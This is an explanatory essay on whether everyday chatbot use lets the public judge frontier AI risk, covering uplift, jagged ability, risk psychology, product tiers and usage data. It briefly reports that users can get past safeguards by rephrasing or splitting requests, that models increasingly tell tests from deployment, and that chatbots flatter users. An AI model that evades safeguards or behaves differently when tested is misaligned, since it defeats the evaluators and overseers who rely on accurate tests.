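# Can the public judge frontier AI risk from everyday chatbot use, and how do AI labs communicate what users do not see?

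## What is being judged, and from what

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first that the general public could easily use, in late 2022, and Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and others followed. Each runs on a large language model, a program that its developers first train to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and then train further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. For most people, "AI" means a chatbot that can draft a letter or explain a rash, and that sometimes gets a date wrong.

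The most serious warnings about AI concern things that rarely happen in a chat window. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 independent experts helped guide, traces its task to a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The summit's declaration identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, problems of control and attacks on computer systems. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals will encounter none of these in an ordinary week. Whether that person can still judge the warnings depends on the system, the danger and the kind of judgement in question, and people who argue about this often have different ones in mind.

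### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time, released or not. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a group of companies, universities and institutes, many of them Chinese, defines the frontier by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power. The group also includes agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using tools and with little human help.

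A consumer chatbot is a conversational product for the general public. It is often free, and it often runs a weaker or more restricted model than the developer's best. ChatGPT's voice mode is an example. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in April that the AI people can talk to feels as if it should be the smartest one, but it isn't. He reported that voice mode gives April 2024 when a user asks how recent its knowledge is. He thinks it is a model from the era of GPT-4o, which was among the best available in 2024 but was well behind by the time he wrote.

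The capability gap is the difference between what frontier systems can do and what ordinary users see them do. It is harder to estimate because AI ability doesn't rise evenly across tasks. This unevenness is usually called "jagged", meaning that a system does very well on some hard tasks and fails on some easy ones. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a school problem as an example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added an irrelevant detail like this. Models have changed since then, so the example illustrates the pattern but doesn't show what current systems get wrong. Mitchell points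 out that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills. A user who expects the same of AI will overestimate it on some tasks and underestimate it on others.

A dual-use capability is one that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, the owner of a small online shop might ask a chatbot to look for security holes in the site, but a thief could use the same list of holes to break in. Removing the danger while keeping the benefit is hard because both come from the same skill.

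How much an AI's ability adds to danger is a separate question, and it depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other resources available, such as the internet. Suppose 100 novices try to bake sourdough with a search engine and 50 succeed, while 60 of another 100 succeed with both a search engine and a chatbot. The uplift is 10 percentage points. If 50 had succeeded in both groups, the uplift would be zero, however impressive the chatbot's advice looked. So a fluent answer about a virus is not in itself evidence that the chatbot makes anyone more dangerous.

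Safeguards are measures meant to stop a released model from giving certain help, such as trained refusals, filters and restricted access. A user who asks which cleaning products make a poisonous gas may get a safety warning instead of instructions. Safeguards make it harder to judge a model from use, because a refusal looks much the same whether the model could have answered well or not at all. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes obtain harmful output despite safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

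Labs report their own tests in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI published one for GPT-5 and Anthropic published one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several labs also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards, but no one can measure a model's level directly. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. That is a weaker finding than showing that the models do help, and headlines can easily blur the two.

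### Four judgements under one name

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, present the thesis of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. An ordinary person judging the risk of AI faces the same three tasks and also has to decide whom to believe, which experts like Narayanan and Kapoor can mostly skip.

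Chatbot use is most informative about what AI can do now, and successes are stronger evidence than failures. If a free chatbot translates a lease correctly, then AI can translate that lease. A failure shows only that one model, in one mode and given one wording, didn't manage the task, and a stronger model may do it easily. Because AI performance is uneven even across similar tasks, one good translation is only modest evidence that the next will be good.

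Forecasting danger is harder. Someone who has used the same product for three years has seen a trend, but that trend depends on the product's price and design as well as on the underlying science. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they told these new readers that the disappointment was a poor reason to agree with them. They asked how good a person's earlier evidence could have been if one update to one product changed their view of where AI is heading. They also discuss a 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he conceded that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed the wrong way. Even someone who understands AI capabilities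 very well can therefore fail to foresee much of the danger.

Using a chatbot gives people a partial check on its developer's credibility. If an assistant advertised as "expert-level" gets a simple tenancy question wrong, the user can fairly discount the company's next boast about it. That mistake is a weaker reason to discount the company's virology test results, which concern a different task and possibly a different model. Users can't repeat those tests at home, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Users therefore have to trust either the company or outside testers.

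What a person believes about AI's capabilities or economic effects does not settle which policies they will support. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) responds to a writer who agrees with them that the economic picture so far fits an ordinary general-purpose technology, but who wants "extraordinary" government measures, including limits on what companies may release, because of cyber and biological risks. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build up society's resilience. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense", yet recommends minimal additional regulation for most uses of today's technology.

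### What a chat shows of each risk

The dangers also need to be separated. Bengio and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as lost jobs. They count both unreliable answers and loss of control as malfunctions. That grouping is reasonable for engineering but unhelpful here, because a chatbot user can see unreliable answers but not loss of control.

Errors that hurt the user include invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. These turn up in ordinary chats, and nearly every chatbot user can recall one. But users notice an error only if they know enough to recognise it. Someone who asks about a drug interaction and gets a confident wrong answer will think it is a good one. AI as Normal Technology also mentions more personal harms, including chatbots that flatter their users and the episodes that people have begun to call "AI psychosis". These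 episodes surprised most observers, and the person having one is probably the last to notice.

Deliberate misuse happens in other people's chats. A fraud victim sees a convincing message but not the prompt behind it. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations, and that an AI agent in a competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They are more guarded about biological weapons, writing that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold people back. About all an innocent user sees of this is the occasional refusal, which tends to feel like an annoyance.

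Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Using a chatbot that answers and then waits for the next question reveals little about this risk, because the concern is about agents with tools, permissions and time. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. They added that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so professional testers could miss a dangerous ability, and the public would be even less likely to notice it.

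Some of the risks that everyday users do not see have already caused considerable real harm. The World Internet Conference group puts misuse and crime in this category, along with damage to information and to critical systems. The group says the conditions that could set off catastrophic risks, including loss of control, remain insufficiently understood. A sceptic who has "never seen it happen" therefore has a much stronger case about catastrophic risks than about misuse, though not seeing something in a chat adds very little to that case.

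### Three positions, and how to test them

According to the underestimation view, everyday use leads people to think AI is weaker than it is. OpenAI holds this view, as does Andrej Karpathy, a researcher from the company's founding team. His remark that a free voice mode fumbles simple questions while a paid coding system does an hour of coherent work prompted Willison's note. The view is strongest as a claim about capability. It applies to danger only if the abilities people miss are ones that do harm. OpenAI also has products to sell, and its favoured term, "capability overhang", is about unused benefit. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the term as the gap between what AI can do and the value people capture from it. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in February, the analyst Benedict Evans suspects that OpenAI talks this way to avoid admitting that it lacks a clear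 market for its product.

On the corrective view, by contrast, everyday failures are a healthy check on exaggeration. Mitchell makes the best argument for this view, which is that the tests behind impressive claims can mislead. Developers measure models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and some of those questions may already have been in the training data. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Systems can also reach the right answer for bad reasons. One network classified skin lesions accurately, in part because photographs of malignant ones more often included a ruler. Everyday use is a cruder test, but the questions are new and the people asking them want real answers. These failures can become outdated, though, and a claim that was exaggerated when last year's free model failed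 may since have become true.

People often attribute this view to Narayanan and Kapoor, who only partly share it. They reject the label of sceptics and compare AI to electricity. They think a technology's risks and benefits arrive when people deploy it, so they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the mistakes chatbots make.

According to the trust view, both camps overrate the importance of chatbot use, and what people want done about AI depends mainly on whether they trust those in charge, how much control they feel they have, and what they value. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to supporting this view. The surveys it reviews, mostly from North America and Europe, show general support for regulation, low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves,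 and often not much more trust in governments. People in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. People who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more worried about particular risks, which fits neither of the other views neatly. The trust view goes further than these findings, because experience with chatbots could matter as well as trust, and a bad experience may be one of the things that lowers trust.

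The three views do make different predictions:

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimation | Users of free or older tools rate AI below its measured ability, and raise their estimates after seeing stronger systems at work | People see the strongest systems and keep the same estimate, or already rated AI too highly |
| Corrective | Hands-on users judge AI more accurately than people who know it from headlines, who overrate it | Regular users judge no better than non-users, or cling to failures that newer models have overcome |
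| Trust | Trust, values and country predict concern and policy support better than chatbot use does; new facts about capability shift estimates more than policy views | People with similar trust and values hold very different policy views depending on which AI tools they have used |

The underestimation and corrective views can both be right about different tasks. The same person may underrate AI at finding software flaws and overrate it at giving medical advice, and averaging the two would make their judgement look good. A survey whose only question is "are you worried about AI?" has a similar problem, because one respondent may be answering about capability, another about the companies, and a third about a law.

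## How people reason from a chatbot's answers to what AI can do

Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may have seen a thousand answers, most of them fine, and read a few warnings about AI in the news. Psychologists have spent more than twenty years comparing what people learn about a risk from experience, such as those answers, with what they learn from description, such as the warnings. They have mostly used small gambles, because the researcher knows the true odds.

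### Reading the odds and clicking a button

In the 2004 paper *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel the same choices between gambles in two forms. Half of the students read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, with no odds shown. Each click drew one outcome from a hidden gamble, and these students could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to play once for real money.

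One choice was between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth slightly more on average (0.8 × 4 = 3.2), but only 36% of the students who read the odds took it, compared with 88% of those who clicked. The 20% chance of getting nothing deterred the readers much more than the clickers. Another choice was between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points. The rarer, larger prize was chosen by 64% of readers and only 12% of clickers.

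The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six choices. Researchers call this the description–experience gap. People who read about a rare event act as if it matters more than its odds warrant, while people who learn from experience act as if it matters less. Neither way of learning reliably leads to better choices. By average payoff, the clickers chose better than the readers in the first example and worse in the second.

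The simplest explanation is that people stop looking too soon. The median student clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button. One button paid 32 points one time in ten, and 18 of the 25 students who tried it never saw the prize. Even with more draws, people are more likely to see a rare event too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which one outcome has a 10% chance. They would see that outcome twice on average, but 392 of them would see it once or never, while 323 would see it three or more times and bring the average up to two.

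Memory may add to this. The later half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, while the earlier half predicted 59%. If people give more weight to recent outcomes, they give even less to rare events, which are unlikely to be among the recent ones.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that the first explanation is nearly sufficient on its own. Prospect theory, the standard account of how people treat stated odds, holds that they overweight small ones. Fox and Hadar obtained the students' raw data and replaced the true odds with the odds each student had actually seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory. If 100 people each draw eight times from the button with the 2.5% prize, about 82 of them will see only zeros, so it makes sense for them to prefer the other button. In Fox and Hadar's own run with 46 students,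 people's estimates of the odds also closely matched what they had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions: Beyond Sample Error*, argued that sampling error does not explain the whole gap. The best evidence is a 2018 review by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, which pools more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, far below the 36 in the original experiment. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and much smaller when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause. In 36% of trials where people chose when to stop sampling, they stopped before seeing every possible outcome. But some of the gap remained even when the samples were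 nearly accurate, so Fox and Hadar's explanation was mostly right but incomplete.

The remedy depends on why chatbot users underestimate rare behavior. If the main reason is that they have seen too few examples, then a user who has seen nothing alarming and isn't alarmed is reasoning sensibly from what they have, and explaining how little they have seen should help. If people also discount rare things they have seen, a user who once watched a chatbot do something disturbing may give it little weight after another hundred ordinary chats.

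### Warnings that arrive after the experience

Hertwig and Wulff describe a similar pattern for real risks in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*. They calculate that if 2 in every 10,000 measles, mumps and rubella vaccinations lead to a seizure, a doctor would have to give 23,024 to have a 99% chance of seeing one. Nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius despite volcanologists' warnings. Most of them have never seen it erupt, and this long run of "all clear" experience may be one reason the warnings don't work.

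People also give a warning more weight when it comes before a run of safe experiences than when it comes after. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. As a result, many warnings about frontier models have reached people who were already comfortable using a chatbot regularly. Experience did not always come first, though, since films about murderous machines reached most people long before any chatbot did.

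Experience can also push in the opposite direction. Hertwig and Wulff describe the "hot-stove effect", named after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and then avoids all stove lids, including cold ones. After one bad outcome, people stay away and never find out whether things have changed. Someone who gave up on AI in 2023 because a chatbot invented a court case may still judge AI by what it could do then. That person underestimates AI because they have too little experience with it, not because daily use has made them complacent.

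### Fear without any experience

Some people fear an AI catastrophe even though nobody has lived through one, so experience can't be all that matters. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic offers an explanation for such fears. He and others had asked people to rate hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on a long list of qualities, and found that many of the qualities went together in two groups, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, while unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people judged it and the more they wanted strict regulation.

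People can rate a hazard high on both of Slovic's dimensions of perceived risk, dread and unfamiliarity, without ever having encountered it. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control would probably rate high on each, whereas a chatbot that helps with homework is familiar and seems easy to close. Someone can therefore be relaxed about ChatGPT and frightened of "AI" without contradicting themselves, because the two words bring different hazards to mind. Slovic's work predates chatbots by decades, so this explanation is an extrapolation from his findings.

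Hertwig and Wulff point to research showing that people judge a risk more likely when a warning breaks it into parts. For example, a list of harms including asthma attacks, lung cancer and heart disease sounds more likely than "Secondhand smoke harms your health". Similarly, a list of engineered viruses, hacked power stations and runaway programs may worry people more than "AI could cause a disaster", even though the total risk is the same.

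Dread is a poor measure of how much harm a hazard does. AI-written fraud is neither exotic nor apocalyptic, so it probably arouses little dread even where it is common. But dread can reflect reasonable concerns that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether a danger is controllable and who bears it. Hertwig and Wulff credit Slovic with showing that people's ideas of risk are richer than the usual technical definitions.

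The button experiments suggest that a regular chatbot user who has never seen AI do serious harm will dismiss rare dangers, while Slovic's ratings suggest that the user may fear them anyway if they are dreadful enough. Both could be true of the same person at different times, depending on whether they have just used a chatbot or read the news.

### What a thousand ordinary chats can rule out

People can learn little about a very rare event from their own chats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one chat in 10 million gives somebody seriously harmful help, and that these chats are spread randomly among users. Someone who has had 1,000 chats would have about a 0.01% chance of having seen one, while a service that handles a billion chats a day would produce about 100 of them daily. A user would need about 7 million chats to have an even chance of seeing one, which would take around 1,900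 years at ten chats a day.

The calculation shows that almost every user could honestly report never having seen a problem while the company's logs recorded 100 new cases each day. Not all of these cases would lead to disaster, because some of the help would give no uplift and some of the people who got it would fail anyway.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three": if an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, *n* trials would pass without the event less than 5% of the time.

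After 1,000 chats with no harmful help, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3%, which is 30,000 times the invented rate of one in 10 million. On a service with a billion chats a day, there could be as many as 3 million harmful ones a day at that bound. A single user would need 30 million chats without harmful help to lower the bound to one in 10 million.

Even this weak bound applies only to chats like the user's own. The students who clicked buttons were sampling the gamble that would later pay them, but a chatbot user's everyday requests aren't a sample of the requests that lead to harmful help. That help goes mainly to people who ask for it, often repeatedly and in disguise. A thousand requests for recipes put a bound on how often recipe requests go wrong, but not on what happens when someone asks for help with a virus. The user also has to be able to recognise a harmful answer, and the model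 behind a product can change, so last year's chats may be evidence about a different system.

A thousand chats are enough to reveal common errors. If 1% of a chatbot's answers contained a mistake that the user would notice, the chance of getting through 1,000 chats without noticing any would be less than one in 20,000. Regular users therefore have good evidence about everyday unreliability but almost none about rare misuse, and they can go wrong when they use their everyday experience to judge the risk of misuse.

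### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then showed participants how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The change between the two estimates shows how far people generalise from one answer to another. The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of AI, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

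For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They reasonably concluded nothing about arithmetic from a right answer about a television sitcom. The researchers then looked for pairs that did change people's minds, so the full collection makes such changes look more common than they are. The results for random pairs are some evidence against the idea that users carelessly extend their experience with meal plans to bioweapons. Many may draw no conclusion about bioweapons from meal plans and base their opinion on something else, such as the news or their general trust in the companies.

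Wrong answers changed people's minds more than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise an estimate. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, it predicted an average 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. In one example, a right answer to a simple colour question was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. That inference would be reasonable about a person, but it can be badly wrong about a system with uneven abilities.

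People can also overestimate a model after seeing it answer correctly. Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, correctly tracked players' positions in a football puzzle, then failed a nearly identical one. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, then failed to say which of two simple actions was clearly wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would also get the other question right.

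Errors like these could make a stronger model do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that both get all arithmetic right. The weaker one can do nothing else, and its user soon learns to give it only arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user sees it handle hard mathematics, reasonably assumes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it single-variable problems too. If there are ten problems of each type, the stronger model gets 20 out of 30 right, while the weaker one gets all 10 of its arithmetic problems right.

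To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. The score for one answer is *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the probability people give to it being right. They then averaged the scores and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. α sets how much the model's wrong answers count. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever they are more than 50% sure it is right, and an α of 99 suits one who needs to be 99% sure, as a doctor might.

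At the 50% setting, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models (0.569) and Alpaca, a small model, had the lowest (0.466). At the 99% setting, Alpaca had the highest score (0.392) and GPT-4 had the lowest (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

The reversal deserves less weight than the headline suggests. GPT-4 was still the best at the 90% setting, and at 99% the top and bottom models differed by only 0.013. The scores were based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and used BERT's predictions of what people would think rather than new human judgements. At the strictest setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. By that measure, people would give GPT-4 and Alpaca each about a 60% chance of being right on questions they were about to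 get wrong. There is stronger evidence that people couldn't tell where either model would fail.

All of these models are from around 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Newer models get many of the same questions right, which leaves fewer wrong answers for people to be overconfident about, but the remaining errors may be harder to predict. People's expectations may have changed too, and Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting such data repeatedly for that reason. They also tested only what people conclude from a single answer, while a regular user has seen hundreds.

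### The argument from compounding errors

A sceptic can argue more strongly from an error rate than from one mistake about colours. Suppose a user finds that a chatbot gets about one step in twenty wrong. Serious harm usually takes many steps, and if a single wrong step ruins the project, the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting each step right. At 95% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds 0.95²⁰ of the time, or 36%, and a 100-step task almost never succeeds. On this argument, a system that makes mistakes in a recipe is unlikely to complete an attack on a power grid.

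The arithmetic is correct, and it explains how an AI can impress people in short exchanges and still disappoint them on long projects. But small changes in reliability make a very large difference:

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An improvement in accuracy from 95% to 99% is easy to miss in ordinary use. Someone who asks ten questions a week would go from seeing one error a fortnight to one every ten weeks, and might not remember either rate. The same improvement takes a 20-step task from usually failing to usually succeeding. So even if the sceptic's argument is right this year, people may see little sign in everyday chatbot use of when it becomes wrong.

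The calculation also assumes that nobody notices a mistake and tries again. If every failure is obvious and the step can be retried once with the same chance of success, reliability per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time. Even a check that catches only four out of five errors, each of which is then corrected, raises reliability per step from 95% to 99%.

This makes the argument weak for software, where people can often tell within seconds whether a program works, and trying again takes almost no time or money. The argument is stronger for physical work, where a failed attempt can use up a week and materials without revealing what went wrong. Retrying also helps little when a model makes the same mistake every time, or when the first failure alerts the victim.

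Mistakes may not be spread evenly either. A model that is right 95% of the time might complete 19 out of 20 tasks perfectly and get the other entirely wrong. Its success rate on whole tasks would then be 95% rather than 36%. Users can't tell which of these cases applies from the average error rate they notice.

The 95% figure may not hold for a different subject or a stronger model. Attackers also don't always need a high success rate. A fraudster whose AI completes the whole scheme 36% of the time can run it on more people. The sceptic's argument works best against claims that an AI will carry out one long, difficult project alone, with no second chances, which describes some of the catastrophic scenarios but very little everyday crime.

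### When fluency looks like ability

Everyday use can also make AI seem *more* capable than it is. In an essay for The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell argues that a chatbot's fluent language and use of "I" encourage people to see it as an individual mind. She also blames the field's name, "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy pushed for in the 1950s, while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing".

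Fluency misleads people because in humans it is usually good evidence of knowledge. Someone who summarizes a book confidently and in detail has probably read it, or at least read about it. Mitchell notes that AI systems can produce equally confident summaries of books that don't exist.

This argument is plausible, but it isn't experimental evidence, and people may see a chatbot as humanlike without overrating its abilities. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika, a companion chatbot, for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Participants liked the chatbots' humanlike qualities, such as emotional warmth, and some became deeply attached, but they still denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. People can apparently respond to a chatbot as a companion without believing there is a person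 inside it. These were unusually devoted users, though, and people who have spent less time with a chatbot may have thought less about what it is.

Participants in the survey by Vafa and colleagues saw a model's answers to test questions but had no conversation with it. They still became too confident that it would get some later questions right, so people can overestimate AI even without a friendly tone. A direct test of Mitchell's argument would show two groups the same answers, written in warm first-person prose for one group and presented as plain search results for the other, and then ask both to predict what the system would get right next.

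Manoli and colleagues cite studies in which one AI system's mistake made people think worse of other AI systems. If that holds for chatbots, a wrong answer from a free assistant could lower someone's opinion of another company's medical AI system, even if they had never used it.

People who overestimate a chatbot may worry too little or too much about its dangers. Someone who thinks it understands medicine may worry too little about a wrong dose, while someone who takes "I don't want to die" as a sincere wish may worry too much about an AI uprising, based on very poor evidence. Mitchell thinks how people picture AI also affects policy. People who see it as a tool may want to regulate it like a medical device or a new car, while those who see it as an agent that could turn on them are more likely to support limits on the computing power used to train it.

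## What consumer chatbots show of frontier models, and what they leave out

The people in Vafa and colleagues' experiments judged one fixed model at a time, but someone who uses ChatGPT at home often doesn't know which model is answering, and OpenAI may replace it next month. How much they see of what frontier models can do also depends on what they ask and which kinds of help the developer blocks.

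### The model behind the chat box

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy argued that people who disagree about AI have often used different products. Some tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before, or saw videos of its voice mode getting silly questions wrong. Others pay as much as $200 a month for agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and use them at work for programming, mathematics or research. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy thinks the two groups are talking past each other because the older free models don't reflect the current state of the technology.

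The voice mode that Willison described that month was a clear case, since its knowledge was about two years out of date. But according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), since 9 September the voice mode has been able to pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the user's plan. Its mistakes from the spring may therefore no longer reflect how it performs.

The model behind a text chat also depends on what the user pays. OpenAI's Luna models are small and fast, its Sol models are stronger, and Astra, which it began to release in September, is its flagship. In August, free users got GPT-5.6 Luna as their default model, with unlimited text chats, while Plus and Pro subscribers got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* pointed out that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning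 models, and that many don't realise this because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the model free users had before.

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in the company's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers containing a factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with the previous free default, and 68% less common with Sol. So on this test, free users got most of the improvement. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified the figures, and long, complicated tasks would probably show a larger difference between small and large models than factual questions do.

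Free users don't always see steady progress. They received GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, and OpenAI updated it on 29 October to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. The updated model's score on the harder version of a health test also fell, from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. A free user who noticed the change could reasonably have thought that AI was getting worse.

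Less than four weeks later, paying users began to receive GPT-6.2 Sol. In OpenAI's tests it followed especially difficult instructions 78.1% of the time, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't mention the free plan or Go, the cheapest paid plan.

Google has widened the same division. Engadget's *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9* reports that people without a subscription would keep only Flash-Lite, the company's most economical model, after previously having a choice of three. At that point Google had opened Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model, only to governments and trusted partners. The differences between plans in autumn 2026 looked like this:

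| Plan | Model in ordinary chats | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | GPT-6 Luna | No Sol or Astra in ordinary chats |
| ChatGPT Plus | GPT-6.2 Sol, from late November | Astra in the Work and Codex tools only |
| ChatGPT Pro | GPT-6.2 Sol, from late November | Astra through the "GPT-6 Pro" option |
| Gemini without a subscription | Flash-Lite | None |
| Google AI Plus | Flash-Lite or Flash | No Pro model |

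Even paying users may not know which model or version they are using. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, it tuned the new version for everyday chats and left a different version in Codex under the same name. Subscribers who use up their GPT-6 messages fall back to Luna. Two people who say they use ChatGPT, or even Sol, could therefore be describing different systems.

### What people ask for

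An ordinary user could have the best model on the market and still see little of how it differs from last year's best. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, and the seventh was the Harvard economist David Deming. To protect privacy, they used an automated classifier to assign a topic to one message from each conversation, with up to ten earlier messages as context.

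Three topics made up about 77% of ChatGPT use: practical guidance such as tutoring or workout plans (29%), writing (24%) and looking for information (24%). About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text the user already had. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages and mathematical calculation for 3%. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier.

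OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that the same three topics led, although requests to make or analyse images and other media had grown to 7.8%. People were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or complete a task at work as outside work.

These shares can make technical use look rarer than it is. Users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 4.2% is about 110 million messages a day about programming. The study also excludes business accounts, where technical work is probably more common. By comparison, Chatterji and colleagues cite research that found 33% of work-related conversations with Claude were about programming.

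They also found that technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT use to about 5% in a year. They suggest that programmers may have moved to other tools, including agents such as Codex. If so, technical work was moving out of chat just as AI was getting much better at it, and people who kept using chat were less likely to see the improvement.

The study can't show how often people try to misuse ChatGPT, because it excludes deleted conversations and banned accounts.

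### Why code improves more visibly than advice

Karpathy thinks everyday requests would show less progress even if everyone had the best model. He attributes this to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts addresses by postcode. The model writes 16 versions, and a testing program runs each one on lists whose correct order is already known. Four versions work and score 1 each, while the other 12 score 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common method, the training software compares each score with that average, which puts the working versions 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The software then adjusts the model to make the choices it made in the working versions more likely and those it made in the failures less likely.

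The software can repeat this on an enormous number of problems without anyone reading the code, but the problems have to be of the right difficulty. If all 16 versions fail, or all 16 work, every version's score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

If the task is instead a letter to a friend whose father has died, no program can test 16 drafts and report which four work. Developers can ask people to rate the letters, which is slow, or train another model to predict people's ratings, which is quick but copies the raters' mistakes. Random mistakes mostly make learning slower. If a judge identifies both good and bad letters correctly 80% of the time, a good letter scores 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2, so the difference between them is 0.6 instead of 1.

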